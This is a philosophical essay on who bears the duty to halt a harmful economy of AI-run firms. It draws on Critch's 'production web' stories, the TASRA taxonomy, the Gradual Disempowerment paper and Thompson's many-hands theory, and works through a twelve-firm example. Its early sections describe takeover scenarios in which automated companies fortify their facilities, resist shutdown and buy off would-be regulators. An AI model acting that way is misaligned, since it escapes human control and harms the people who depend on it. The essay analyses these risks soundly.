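# The Problem of Many Hands in AI-Run Economies: Why Nobody Might See Halting Them as Their Job

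## The AI-run economy that nobody is charged with stopping

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying which individual is responsible for something that many people brought about together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 paper on public officials. In a large organisation, a bad result can follow from dozens of small approvals, none of which looked at the time like a decision to cause it.

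The problem of many hands would be acute in an economy made up mostly of companies run by AI systems. Machines would make most of the decisions, and the remaining people would be directors, shareholders, customers and officials, each with a small piece of ownership or oversight. If the companies together began to do serious harm, many of these people would have to act at about the same time to halt them. Halting here means stopping or winding down the harmful operation of the whole network, rather than switching off one AI system or closing one firm. Quite possibly none of these people would see that as their job.

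### The production web

The most detailed picture of such an economy is fictional. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told several short stories in which humanity dies out through AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. He uses the term "production web" for a network of automated companies that supply one another and can run without human input.

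In the basic version, software firms sell "management assistants" that direct staff so well that managers hand over their jobs. Companies that don't adopt them fall behind. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than companies with people in them, and robotic manufacturers build whatever the others need. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers on generous terms. Goods become very cheap. Then the companies gradually use up things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

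Several people in the story are in a position to object. The board members are "concerned and overwhelmed", and cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Regulators cannot follow the companies' activities, because the companies have replaced banks with digital currencies and leave no paper trail. Lawyers find it difficult or impossible to make a case for harm, because antitrust policy in the story uses the consumer welfare standard, roughly a test of whether consumers end up worse off, and consumers are enjoying plentiful cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs.

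Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. In another the banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom; stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose significance. In this version people appeal to officials to shut the web down, but governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they don't shut it down.

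A faster version takes a year or two and involves decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and earn digital currency on their own account. Well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice early, but the programs order their own fortified facilities before anyone coordinates a response. Some officials worry but move slowly because the programs, unlike a pandemic, appear to be doing good. They build free houses, and they give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise have supported regulation.

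Critch wanted the variants to show a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to hold back one member. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company will not be enough, and a halt has to cover the whole network.

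He offers two explanations of the catastrophe, and in neither does he identify a person who should have stopped it. He regards them as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant role but none being the primary cause. In the second, competitive pressure produced processes that gradually shut humans out of control.

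Critch makes a fair case that competition would push companies towards automation, but in his story he mostly stipulates that every attempt to stop them fails. Boards can ordinarily replace a chief executive or vote to wind a company up, and he does not explain why these boards do neither. He was open about wanting people to acknowledge a problem before anyone had a solution to it, and he thought the problem tractable.

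### "Diffusion of responsibility"

Two years later *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, included the story in its classification. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, as Critch was then. The paper sorts risks by accountability, using a decision tree whose first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, further questions about what the group expected and intended lead to five types of risk, from a laboratory prototype with unexpectedly large effects to weapons that states build on purpose. If not, the risk is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", which includes the production web.

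Critch and Russell's real-life example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, but they doubt that this will always be possible.

The label "diffusion of responsibility" needs some care, because psychologists and ethicists generally use it to mean that each person feels less duty, or bears less blame, when others could also have acted. Type 1 is about the absence of a single accountable maker or user. A technology with one identifiable maker could still have many bystanders who each leave halting it to the others.

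Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. AI spread while it was useful to the people who used it.
2. People gradually handed control to AI systems, because competition rewarded companies for automating their own work and for dealing with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or shut down.
4. Once the web had closed into a loop, its companies had no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they did harm.

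The third step decides whether there is a halt, but it gets the least explanation. Critch and Russell attribute it to pace, saying that the change from helpful to harmful is so gradual that collective action is hard to set off, and that the change later becomes irreversible. They also note that fossil fuel and tobacco companies have been very hard to regulate or shut down, partly because they interfered with their regulators, and that an AI industry might do the same faster. Dependence makes things worse, because even in the best ending of the 2023 version, where people do orchestrate a shutdown, it brings decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. The public would blame any famine on the official who ordered that halt, whereas an official who did nothing would be one of many who let things run on.

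Their remedy is regulatory foresight and coordination, with the US Food and Drug Administration as the precedent for an oversight body that algorithms lacked.

### Would people really let it happen?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the idea from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that these systems have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to work, think and take part. Once machines do those things more cheaply, they argue, the systems no longer need people, and people lose their influence. The argument does not depend on a sudden takeover or an AI plotting for power.

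Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply that they might not. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Strikes would lose force if employers could hire competent AI workers instead, and so would boycotts as human customers came to control a smaller share of resources. Living standards may even rise for a while, which would hide the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but think nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

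In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks this kind of scenario makes people far too passive. He criticises Gradual Disempowerment and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller AI harms accumulate into collapse. He calls both technologically deterministic because technology advances, society receives it, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Both leave out feedback that would slow the process, as well as mobilisation, revolt and open conflict. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to go different ways, whereas the gradual scenarios describe one uniform decline.

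This is a good objection to any forecast in which society gradually and quietly becomes disempowered, but it is weaker against the claim that nobody would halt the network. Jedlička offers his historical cases mainly as heuristics, and he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also predicts an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI companies. These are much the same people governments would have had to fight in Critch's third version, so a society with more conflict might be no better at halting the network. A more important disagreement is whether strict countries can stay strict while others boom. If they can, the web never becomes complete. Critch assumes they cannot, and neither side has direct evidence, because no such economy exists.

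### How far firms are AI-run in 2026

The scenario remains hypothetical. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey in May and June, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues of $1bn or more were scaling AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work in several steps, in at least one business function. At smaller organisations it was 22%. In manufacturing, which a production web would need, the figure was 3%, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Companies that go further are small. Founders and investors in The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describe an agent managing a laboratory build of roughly $500,000 and a drug start-up with no employees. Andon Labs runs shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, as its co-founder told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s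 office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but the company itself employs the staff of its San Francisco shop, and one of its agents lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived together. The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) each had $300 and a computer, and they earned nothing in 72 hours. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that AI-driven commerce will come to less than $50bn this year, roughly 3% of US e-commerce sales, and this is retail, which is very different from automated companies supplying one another.

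### Blame for the harm and the duty to halt

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five different things. Suppose a dam gives way after a week of rain and floods the valley below.

| Sense of responsibility | Meaning | When the dam fails | In the production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having contributed to the outcome | The rain, and an operator who opened the wrong gate in good faith | Every company, and in a small way its customers |
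| Backward-looking | Being open to blame for something that has happened | The engineer who signed off an inspection she never made | Unclear; perhaps those who saw the harm and carried on |
| Forward-looking | Having the job of making sure that something happens or does not happen | The manager on duty, who must warn the valley | For a halt, nobody by name |
| Accountability | Having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences | The head of the water company, before a minister who can dismiss him | Directors, to their shareholders, each for one company |
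| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm or to be punished for it | The water company, which may owe damages even if nobody was careless | Hard to establish while goods are cheap |

The manager on duty has forward-looking responsibility for the dam before any rain falls. If she does her job perfectly and the dam still fails, she deserves no blame. The operator helped cause the flood and may not deserve any either. Critch's remark that no agent was primarily causally responsible therefore doesn't show that nobody had the job of stopping the harm. Someone who contributed almost nothing to a harm can still have the job of ending it, as a fire crew must put out fires it did not start.

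Conversely, the programmers who sold the first management assistants may deserve some blame for what followed but be unable to stop it. By the time the harm is visible, they may have retired and have no control over any company in the web.

Blame is also easier to divide than a duty to halt. A court or a historian can assign large shares of blame to some people and tiny shares to others, and this makes sense even if the shares are rough. But if ten thousand people each hold a small part of the duty to halt, and nobody's part includes giving the order, the companies keep running.

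They are linked. A director who expects blame or a bill for damages may act to avoid it, which is the hope behind using liability as a remedy. A person who had the named job of ordering a halt and failed to do so is easy to blame afterwards. If nobody had the job, blame has to rest on vaguer grounds, such as having profited or kept quiet.

Institutions have distributed power so that no single person could halt an AI-run economy. This is a serious objection to saying that a company director has a duty to halt it, since she can close only her own company. But institutions can change how power is distributed. One way would be to create a stop authority, a named person or body with both the power and the duty to order a halt.

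### Twelve firms

In a hypothetical economy, twelve AI-run firms supply one another with power, parts, freight and credit. Each has a board, shareholders and a regulator, and each gains $2bn by continuing to operate. Together they do $120bn of harm to the public. The harm ends only if at least nine of them halt, because any four can keep the whole process going.

If *k* firms halt, the firms still running gain a total of 2 × (12 − *k*) billion dollars. The harm is $120bn if *k* is eight or less and zero if *k* is nine or more.

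| Firms that halt | Gains of the firms still running | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24bn | $120bn | −$96bn |
| 1 | $22bn | $120bn | −$98bn |
| 8 | $8bn | $120bn | −$112bn |
| 9 | $6bn | $0 | +$6bn |
| 12 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Everyone together is far better off if nine firms halt than if none do. If only eight halt, the result is worse than if none had, because those eight give up their gains and the public still suffers all of the harm. A board that halts its firm alone loses $2bn and prevents none of the harm. Its choice affects the harm only if exactly eight of the other eleven firms also halt, because its own halt is then the ninth, which ends the harm.

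Real harms would seldom stop at a sharp threshold, and the sums leave out what people lose when goods and services they rely on disappear. Critch and Russell thought this loss could be as severe as famine. In the example, halting nine firms is worth it as long as the disruption costs less than $102bn, which is the $120bn of harm prevented minus the $18bn the nine firms give up.

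## Why it is hard to blame one person for what many people did

Suppose the twelve firms keep running, the public suffers the $120bn of harm, and an inquiry has to say whom to blame. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, proposed judging each official personally. He rejected both blaming the people at the top and blaming everyone, because he thought either approach distorts the notion of responsibility.

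### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes whose host does not vouch for them, gives Thompson's main objection that leaders have only imperfect control over the people below them. Leaders also accept this kind of blame rather easily. An official who announces "I accept full responsibility" looks courageous, and people often stop asking who did what. Thompson noted in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that such leaders typically suffer few consequences.

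The hierarchical answer has another problem with the twelve firms. Each chief executive has authority only over their own firm, and nobody is in charge of the whole network.

Collective responsibility spreads the blame over every member of the group, or puts it on the group itself. According to the notes, Thompson objected that this leaves no room for degrees of blame. We usually blame an official who protested against a policy less than one who went along with it, but both belong to the group. In 2014 he added that individuals feel the penalties and have to carry out the reforms even when the organisation is formally blamed. He accepted fining organisations and left open whether they are moral agents, but he objected to holding *only* them responsible.

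### Personal responsibility and its excuses

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives a causal and a volitional criterion for personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her acts or omissions are a cause of it, and that she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal criterion sets a threshold. On the ordinary test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Many people's acts can pass this test, so singling out one person takes a further judgement. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004, a reprint of his 1980 paper) gives the example of an oil executive who contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig did. We may still name him as one of the most important causes if his failures were a dereliction of duty. The volitional criterion allows for degrees, since people can be more or less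 able to act otherwise. Thompson notes that an inquiry can therefore call one official more responsible than another without dividing compensation in the same proportions.

Thompson tested the criteria on excuses that American officials had used. Some said the matter was not their job, an excuse that falls under the causal criterion. According to the student notes, he accepted this from people whose office was far from the decision. Advisers were a harder case. An adviser may be excused because somebody else decides, but the excuse weakens the more influence she had. In the twelve firms, a payroll clerk could use this excuse, but a finance director who urged the board to keep running could not. Other officials said their acts made no difference because a substitute would have done the same, and Thompson thought this excuse usually fails.

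Under the volitional criterion, ignorance does not excuse people who deliberately avoided knowing or who negligently failed to find out. In Thompson's view, an executive who did not foresee a drilling team's particular mistake is not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because the company rewarded speed. Similarly, a manager in the network who knew that all her customers were machines and that nobody was watching the water had reason to ask about it, even if she did not predict which river would run dry.

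Officials also plead that they had no choice. Thompson says we should not take this literally. They usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship but still chooses between the two. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to demand more spending on safety. So the plea changes what we blame someone for and may reduce the blame, but it rarely removes it.

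Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. We may find nobody who caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but we may find several people who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

### Five conditions and one manager

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel and several co-authors defined the problem more strictly. On their definition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. In Thompson's version, responsible individuals may well exist but are difficult to find.

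Whether one person can be blamed depends on the conditions for blame. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, lists five: freedom of action, foreseeability, wrongdoing, causality and capacity. It credits them to Neelke Doorn and to Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues. A person must meet each condition at least to some extent. Many philosophers use only two, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), but the longer list makes it easier to see which condition is not met in a given case.

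Van de Poel and his co-authors use climate change as their example. The emissions from one car ride are too diffuse to cause smog or alter the climate, as Galvin and Harris (2014) point out, while millions of drivers together do serious damage. A driver may know this and be free to take the train, yet still fail to meet the conditions of having caused the harm and being able to prevent it. E-International Relations quotes van de Poel and colleagues as saying that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". In a later chapter, van de Poel and Sand say it would be eccentric to hold each person responsible for the whole of climate change, which is beyond any individual's control. But they think individuals have some obligations, such as seeing to it that governments reach collective agreements.

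Suppose the freight firm in the twelve-firm example has one human manager who can order it to halt. She knows roughly what the network is doing and keeps the firm running. As Thompson advises, the table covers two outcomes, the whole harm and the operation of her own firm.

| Condition | The $120bn of harm | Keeping the freight firm running |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (the means to act otherwise) | Fails: she can halt one firm, and the harm ends only if nine halt | Holds |
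| Causal contribution | Fails on the ordinary test: the harm would happen without her firm | Holds |
| Knowledge | Holds once the harm is public; before that it depends on what she should have noticed | Holds |
| Freedom to act otherwise | Mostly holds: shareholders may dismiss her, but nobody coerces her | Mostly holds |
| Wrongdoing | Doubtful: she broke no rule against running a freight firm | Doubtful, unless she had a duty to halt |

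The argument that the freight firm's manager did not cause the harm is weaker than it looks. For outcomes that more than enough people helped to bring about, Thompson loosens the ordinary test of causation and counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The harm needs four firms, so if only three others were running, the freight firm would be necessary. On a test of this kind, its manager does contribute. Braham and van Hees (2009) also rely on the choice of test in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, where they call general claims that individual responsibility falls short "too quick".

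It is harder to show that the manager had the capacity to prevent the harm. We can avoid this problem by asking only about her own firm, but then we can blame her for much less. Thompson concedes that, in general, the harm still exceeds the sum of what individuals did, even after we have blamed each of them as far as we fairly can.

It is doubtful in both columns that the manager did wrong. We can blame her for failing to halt only if some norm required her to, and in the example no law, contract or professional code did. A general moral duty to stop taking part in serious harm might apply, but she would reply that she supplied cheap freight lawfully and that halting would have helped nobody. Her blame therefore depends heavily on whether anyone had made halting her job beforehand.

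Blame may also depend on what the other eleven managers know. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt over outcomes, describes a large group who pour a solvent into a lake because a reliable source has wrongly told them it is harmless. Together they pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam also pours some in, knowing it is toxic. His share makes no difference, and we can be indignant at him for his recklessness but, it seems, not for the dead fish. If everyone had known, each person's bad will would help explain the deaths, and each could be blamed for them. By this reasoning, if the freight manager alone understands the harm, she is to blame only for carelessness with other people's lives. If all twelve managers understand it and carry on, each is to blame for the $120bn. This is odd, since her conduct is the same in both cases, but I'm not sure which of the two conclusions to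 reject.

### "If I stop, someone else will do it"

Suppose the freight manager says that if she had halted, another carrier would have taken her contracts within a week. Thompson notes that this excuse is more common in official life than in private life, because organisations replace people easily. He objects that if we accept it from one person, we have to accept it from everyone, and then nobody is responsible. The manager clears herself by pointing to the rival who would have carried the freight and been responsible instead, but the rival can point to a third carrier, who can point back to her.

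Thompson's argument depends on the assumption that a principle which clears everyone is mistaken. Many readers will agree, but the argument won't persuade someone who is content to say that nobody is responsible. A case in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* supports him more directly. Two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her. Each can truthfully say that she would have died anyway, yet each is fully responsible. Sharing responsibility need not reduce it, although people often treat it as if it did. The comparison with the freight manager is imperfect, because shooting a mayor is wrong whatever anyone else does, while carrying freight is wrong only because of what the network does with it.

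According to the student notes, Thompson allowed some exceptions. The excuse may be acceptable when the fault is fairly harmless. It is also stronger when the replacement would have been worse. His example was Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. The freight manager could make a similar case if she used her position to slow the firm down or to persuade other boards to halt, but not if she runs the firm just as a replacement would.

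The excuse may still be correct as a prediction. Suppose nine firms halt, which should end the harm, but one newcomer starts up to take the business they gave up. Four firms are now running, and the public suffers the full $120bn. A manager who foresees this has a poor defence for carrying on, but she has good reason to want a halt that also binds newcomers.

### "My share makes no difference"

Even if no other firm would have taken her firm's place, a manager can say that its share changed nothing. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a case in which every wrongdoer could say this. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and each press raises the current by a step too small for the victim to feel, until the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method so that each presses only once, which raises the current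 by one tiny step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. An act that harms nobody on its own can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. By the same reasoning, keeping the freight firm running is wrong because it is one of a set of operations that together do $120bn of harm.

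Parfit took the group that does the harm to be the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the example, any nine of the twelve firms make up such a group. Each firm belongs to 165 of the 220 possible groups of nine, so nobody can show whether a particular firm is in the guilty group.

His view of helping is more cautious than his view of harming. Where people can do good only together, he held that each ought to play her part if, among other things, she believes enough others will play theirs. A manager who expects no other firm to halt does not meet that condition. So the freight manager's obligation depends on whether we see a halt as ceasing to harm people or as a costly contribution to rescuing them. The torturers' case is not ambiguous in this way, because pressing the buttons helps nobody.

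Shelly Kagan doubted that cases like the torturers' exist. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) he argued that if a thousand steps take a victim from no pain to severe pain, some step must change how the victim would describe the pain, so some torturer does make a difference. None of the torturers knows which one it is, so each risks being that person. *Taxing Meat* summarises his better-known case, which is about buying meat. Most purchases change nothing, but any of them might make the butcher place a new order. If he orders 25 chickens after every 25 sales, each customer has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, which averages one bird per customer.

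The twelve-firm example has a sharp trigger, the ninth halt, so Kagan's method applies directly. Halting costs the freight manager's firm $2bn and might prevent $120bn of harm. Leaving disruption aside, it is worth doing if the chance of being the ninth to halt is more than 1 in 60. If she had no idea how many of the other firms would halt, and thought every number from zero to eleven equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 12. Her halt would then prevent $10bn of harm on average, five times its cost.

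Real managers know more than that. The next table assumes that each of the other firms halts with the same probability, independently of the rest.

| Chance that each other firm halts | Chance that exactly eight of the eleven do | Average harm her halt prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00012% | About $144,000 |
| 30% | 0.37% | $0.45bn |
| 40% | 2.3% | $2.8bn |
| 50% | 8.1% | $9.7bn |
| 70% | 25.7% | $30.8bn |

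Halting is worth the cost to the manager's firm only if each other firm is at least about 38% likely to halt. When no firm has halted or is expected to, the excuse holds up well on Kagan's own terms, and that is when someone has to go first. Boards do watch one another, though, and the manager has options besides halting alone. She could promise to halt if eight others sign the same promise, which would cost her firm nothing unless the harm ended. Van de Poel and Sand's obligation to help bring about collective agreements would apply to her, and she could be to blame for never making the offer even if she was not to blame for failing to halt alone.

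Julia Nefsky, replying to Kagan in 2011, argued that he had not shown that every collective harm has a trigger, a single step that makes the difference. The torturers' victim may at some point begin to describe the pain as worse, but this does not have to mean that the latest step made it worse. If a harm has no sharp boundary, there may be no single step that causes it. A person deciding whether to stop would then have no chance of causing the harm to weigh against what they would lose by stopping.

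Nefsky's objection is weak for a network that fails at exactly four firms, but stronger for the slow losses of farmland and drinking water in Critch's story. A region can go from fertile to barren without any one contract making the difference, especially if thousands of companies and millions of customers are involved. If only twelve large firms were involved, each would have a visible share of even a gradual harm, about $10bn if they contributed equally, and could not truthfully say that its share made no difference. That excuse is therefore strongest for customers and small shareholders. If Nefsky is right, Kagan's reply does not apply to them, and the case for blaming them has to rest on something like Parfit's claim about sets of acts.

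### Who designed the network?

In his later papers Thompson accepts that blame for past acts cannot account for all the harm, and he turns to the design of organisations. Many disasters come from an organisation's structure. People who had the knowledge and power to change a harmful structure, but did not, may be responsible for the harm that follows, even on a large scale. But many people usually shape a structure too, through decisions and failures to decide over many years, and some of them have left.

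Thompson therefore focuses on responsibility for preventing future failures. He proposes that an independent body first investigate the failure and separate individual mistakes from defects in the structure. Named overseers are then appointed to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, we know whom to blame, even if many people caused the next disaster. Thompson admits that his solution, ironically, adds more hands, but these have a precisely defined job.

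The overseers must be independent, which corresponds to acting without compulsion, and knowledgeable, which corresponds to acting without ignorance. It is hard to meet both requirements because people usually learn how an industry works by working in it, which can make them less independent.

His cases show how the scheme can go wrong. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to blame individuals and attributed the failure to factors such as a lack of imagination, so its report was a poor guide to which offices needed redesigning. It did propose a National Intelligence Director, but the director never received the budget and staffing powers the job required. Before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, several agencies shared oversight of drilling and none had overall authority. The main one was also responsible for promoting the industry. After the financial crisis, the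 US Senate voted for an independent board to choose which agency rated each new bond, to stop banks from shopping around for good ratings, but the final law did not include the board.

Nobody designed the network of twelve firms. It is made up of contracts between pairs of firms, up to 66 if every firm trades with every other, and the parties to one contract need not know about the rest. Each board designed at most its own firm. The vendors of the management assistants come closest, because their product may run in all twelve firms, but they did not decide which firms would trade with each other.

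Thompson's account partly covers this case, because he also blames people who could have redesigned a structure and failed to. In the network, those people would be legislators and regulators. In Critch's story, though, regulators have the power to act early, when the companies seem to be doing good, and understand the danger only after losing much of that power. Thompson had noticed the same mismatch in ordinary organisations, where the people who knew about a defect were often not the ones who could fix it.

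His remedy also needs somebody to appoint the overseers. In each of his three cases, a national government with authority over the organisations did this. If the twelve firms are based in several countries, each with its own overseer, the overseers are in much the same position as the twelve boards. An overseer with authority over eight of the firms could close all eight, and the remaining four would still do the full $120bn of harm.

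## Whether a company or an unorganised crowd can be responsible

If an inquiry blamed each manager as much as is fair, it would still not have assigned blame for all of the $120bn of harm. Some philosophers would blame the twelve firms themselves for the rest. Others think even a crowd of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise.

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) starts with the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that left Zeebrugge for Dover in 1987. Almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry was extremely careless about safety, yet nobody ended up legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from several people's choices but that none of them is responsible for. Braham and van Hees have studied formally when such voids arise.

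List warns that disliking responsibility voids does not prove that companies can be responsible. If a freak coincidence of pedestrian traffic causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, nobody is to blame. Perhaps the ferry disaster was like that. Anyone who wants to blame the company has to show that a company is the right kind of thing to blame.

### Companies that decide

The American philosopher Peter French argued from 1979 onwards that a company can be responsible. A company has what he called an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and powers and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. If a dispatcher at a freight firm borrows a lorry for the weekend, that is his own act. If the board votes under the firm's rules, and in line with its policy, to serve a new region, French would say the firm has acted intentionally, for reasons of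 its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* lists three features French looked for in a responsible group: a rational way of choosing a common course of action, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those outside the group, and defined roles that carry powers. An unorganised crowd, such as people waiting at a bus stop, has none of these.

One practical objection is that companies often don't decide things the way their organisation charts suggest. The real decision may happen in a corridor before the meeting. This makes it harder to find out what a company intended, but it does not show that companies never intend anything.

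Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more general theory in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. A group agent is an organisation with procedures for forming aims and acting on them. List gives three conditions that anyone, human or not, must meet to be open to blame:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and be guided by the judgement.
- It has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
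- It has the freedom and control to choose.

A company can gather information about the damage it does at least as well as one person can. It can also have alternatives, as when a board considers a safer plan and turns it down. Whether it can make moral judgements depends on how people have designed it. List therefore suggests that the law should refuse a charter or operating licence to a powerful organisation without suitable procedures. Under this proposal, if the ferry company could not meet the conditions, it should never have been allowed to run ferries.

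List draws on the social sciences to argue that group agents are real, not just a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do by crediting them with aims and beliefs. If economists cannot explain firms without doing so, List thinks we have some reason to believe that firms really have aims and beliefs, though he accepts that other considerations could defeat that reason.

### How a board can reject what every director wants

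A company's view can differ from the majority view of its directors. If it couldn't, there would be little point in blaming the company as well as them. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows the difference with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can afford the loss. One doubts that the protection would work, another that the danger is serious, and the third that they can afford it, so each opposes the sacrifice. But each question gets two yes votes, so if they vote question by question and act on the results, the company makes a sacrifice that all its owners oppose.

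The puzzle can also work against a halt. Suppose the freight firm's policy is to halt if it seriously damages drinking water, farmland or air. Its three directors disagree about which of these the firm damages.

| | Water? | Farmland? | Air? | Should the firm halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Director B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
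| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

If the board votes on each kind of damage and applies its policy to the results, it finds no serious damage and the firm keeps running, although every director thinks it should halt. If the board votes only on the last column, the firm halts, but its records show that it did so despite finding no serious damage. Pettit argues that a group cannot always both follow its members' opinions and keep its own judgements consistent. Groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency, because otherwise nobody would take them seriously.

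The directors in the table could quickly solve their problem by comparing conclusions, and we could blame them if they noticed it and stuck to the procedure anyway. The dilemma is more troubling when decisions build up over years. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending, and by September those votes limit what it can consistently say about the rest of the budget. The freight firm may similarly have voted long ago to honour all its contracts, and later to sign a long contract with the power firm. Its present directors may be running it under commitments that none of them would make today.

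How often this happens is an empirical question. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a test of the dilemma that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and treats the dilemma as a lesson in designing institutions rather than as evidence of group minds. This result weakens the argument that a company's blame is separate from its members' blame. It matters less to whether the freight firm can be responsible at all, because List's three conditions are about the firm's procedures, which can be good even if its verdicts always match its directors' opinions.

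### The individualist objection

In 1948, when people were asking whether the whole German nation was guilty of Nazi crimes, the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" and said that only individuals bear moral responsibility. Narveson (2002) argues similarly in *Collective responsibility* that groups act only through their members, so any moral claim about a group has to turn into claims about what particular people must do. On this view, if a crime belonged to the group and could not be broken down into what its members did, there would be no just way to divide the punishment.

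Lewis's worry is mainly about fairness. French's answer is that a company can be to blame whether or not any given member is. Blaming the freight firm therefore does not accuse its payroll clerk of anything. List compares the company to a person, whose visual cortex helps her act but is not responsible for what she does.

The clerk may still suffer for it, though. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, points out that sanctions on a group inevitably fall on its members, and concludes that we should blame only groups whose members can fairly share the blame. This seems right about punishment, but an order to halt need not be a punishment. A city can close a dangerous bridge without deciding that anyone deserves to lose the use of it, and a government could halt the freight firm on the same basis, ideally with some compensation for the clerk.

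Narveson also claims that only individuals have the kind of agency that blame requires. In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), Cooper argued that we do blame nations, towns and clubs, and that we cannot translate this into blame for particular people, because a club remains the same club while its members come and go. French added that some things are true only of groups, such as having disbanded. These arguments show that talk about groups is not always shorthand for talk about individuals. They don't show that groups are moral agents, since we can also say that a traffic jam dispersed. List's conditions are a better reply to Narveson, because a well-designed company might meet them and a traffic jam doesn't.

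Much of this disagreement disappears in the case of a halt. If the freight firm has a duty to stop, it can do so only if some director proposes it and enough others vote for it, and Narveson could say that these people had the duty all along. List also accepts that individuals, including directors, shareholders, founders and even regulators, may be responsible for their roles in what a company does. They would still disagree about whether any blame is left over once we have judged all of these people.

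Narveson also thinks that responsibility shrinks when people cannot freely join or leave a group. A shareholder in one of the twelve firms can sell her shares. But customers in Critch's story, who deal with the companies freely at first, come to depend on them for basic needs. On this reasoning, they would bear less and less responsibility for staying as the harm grew.

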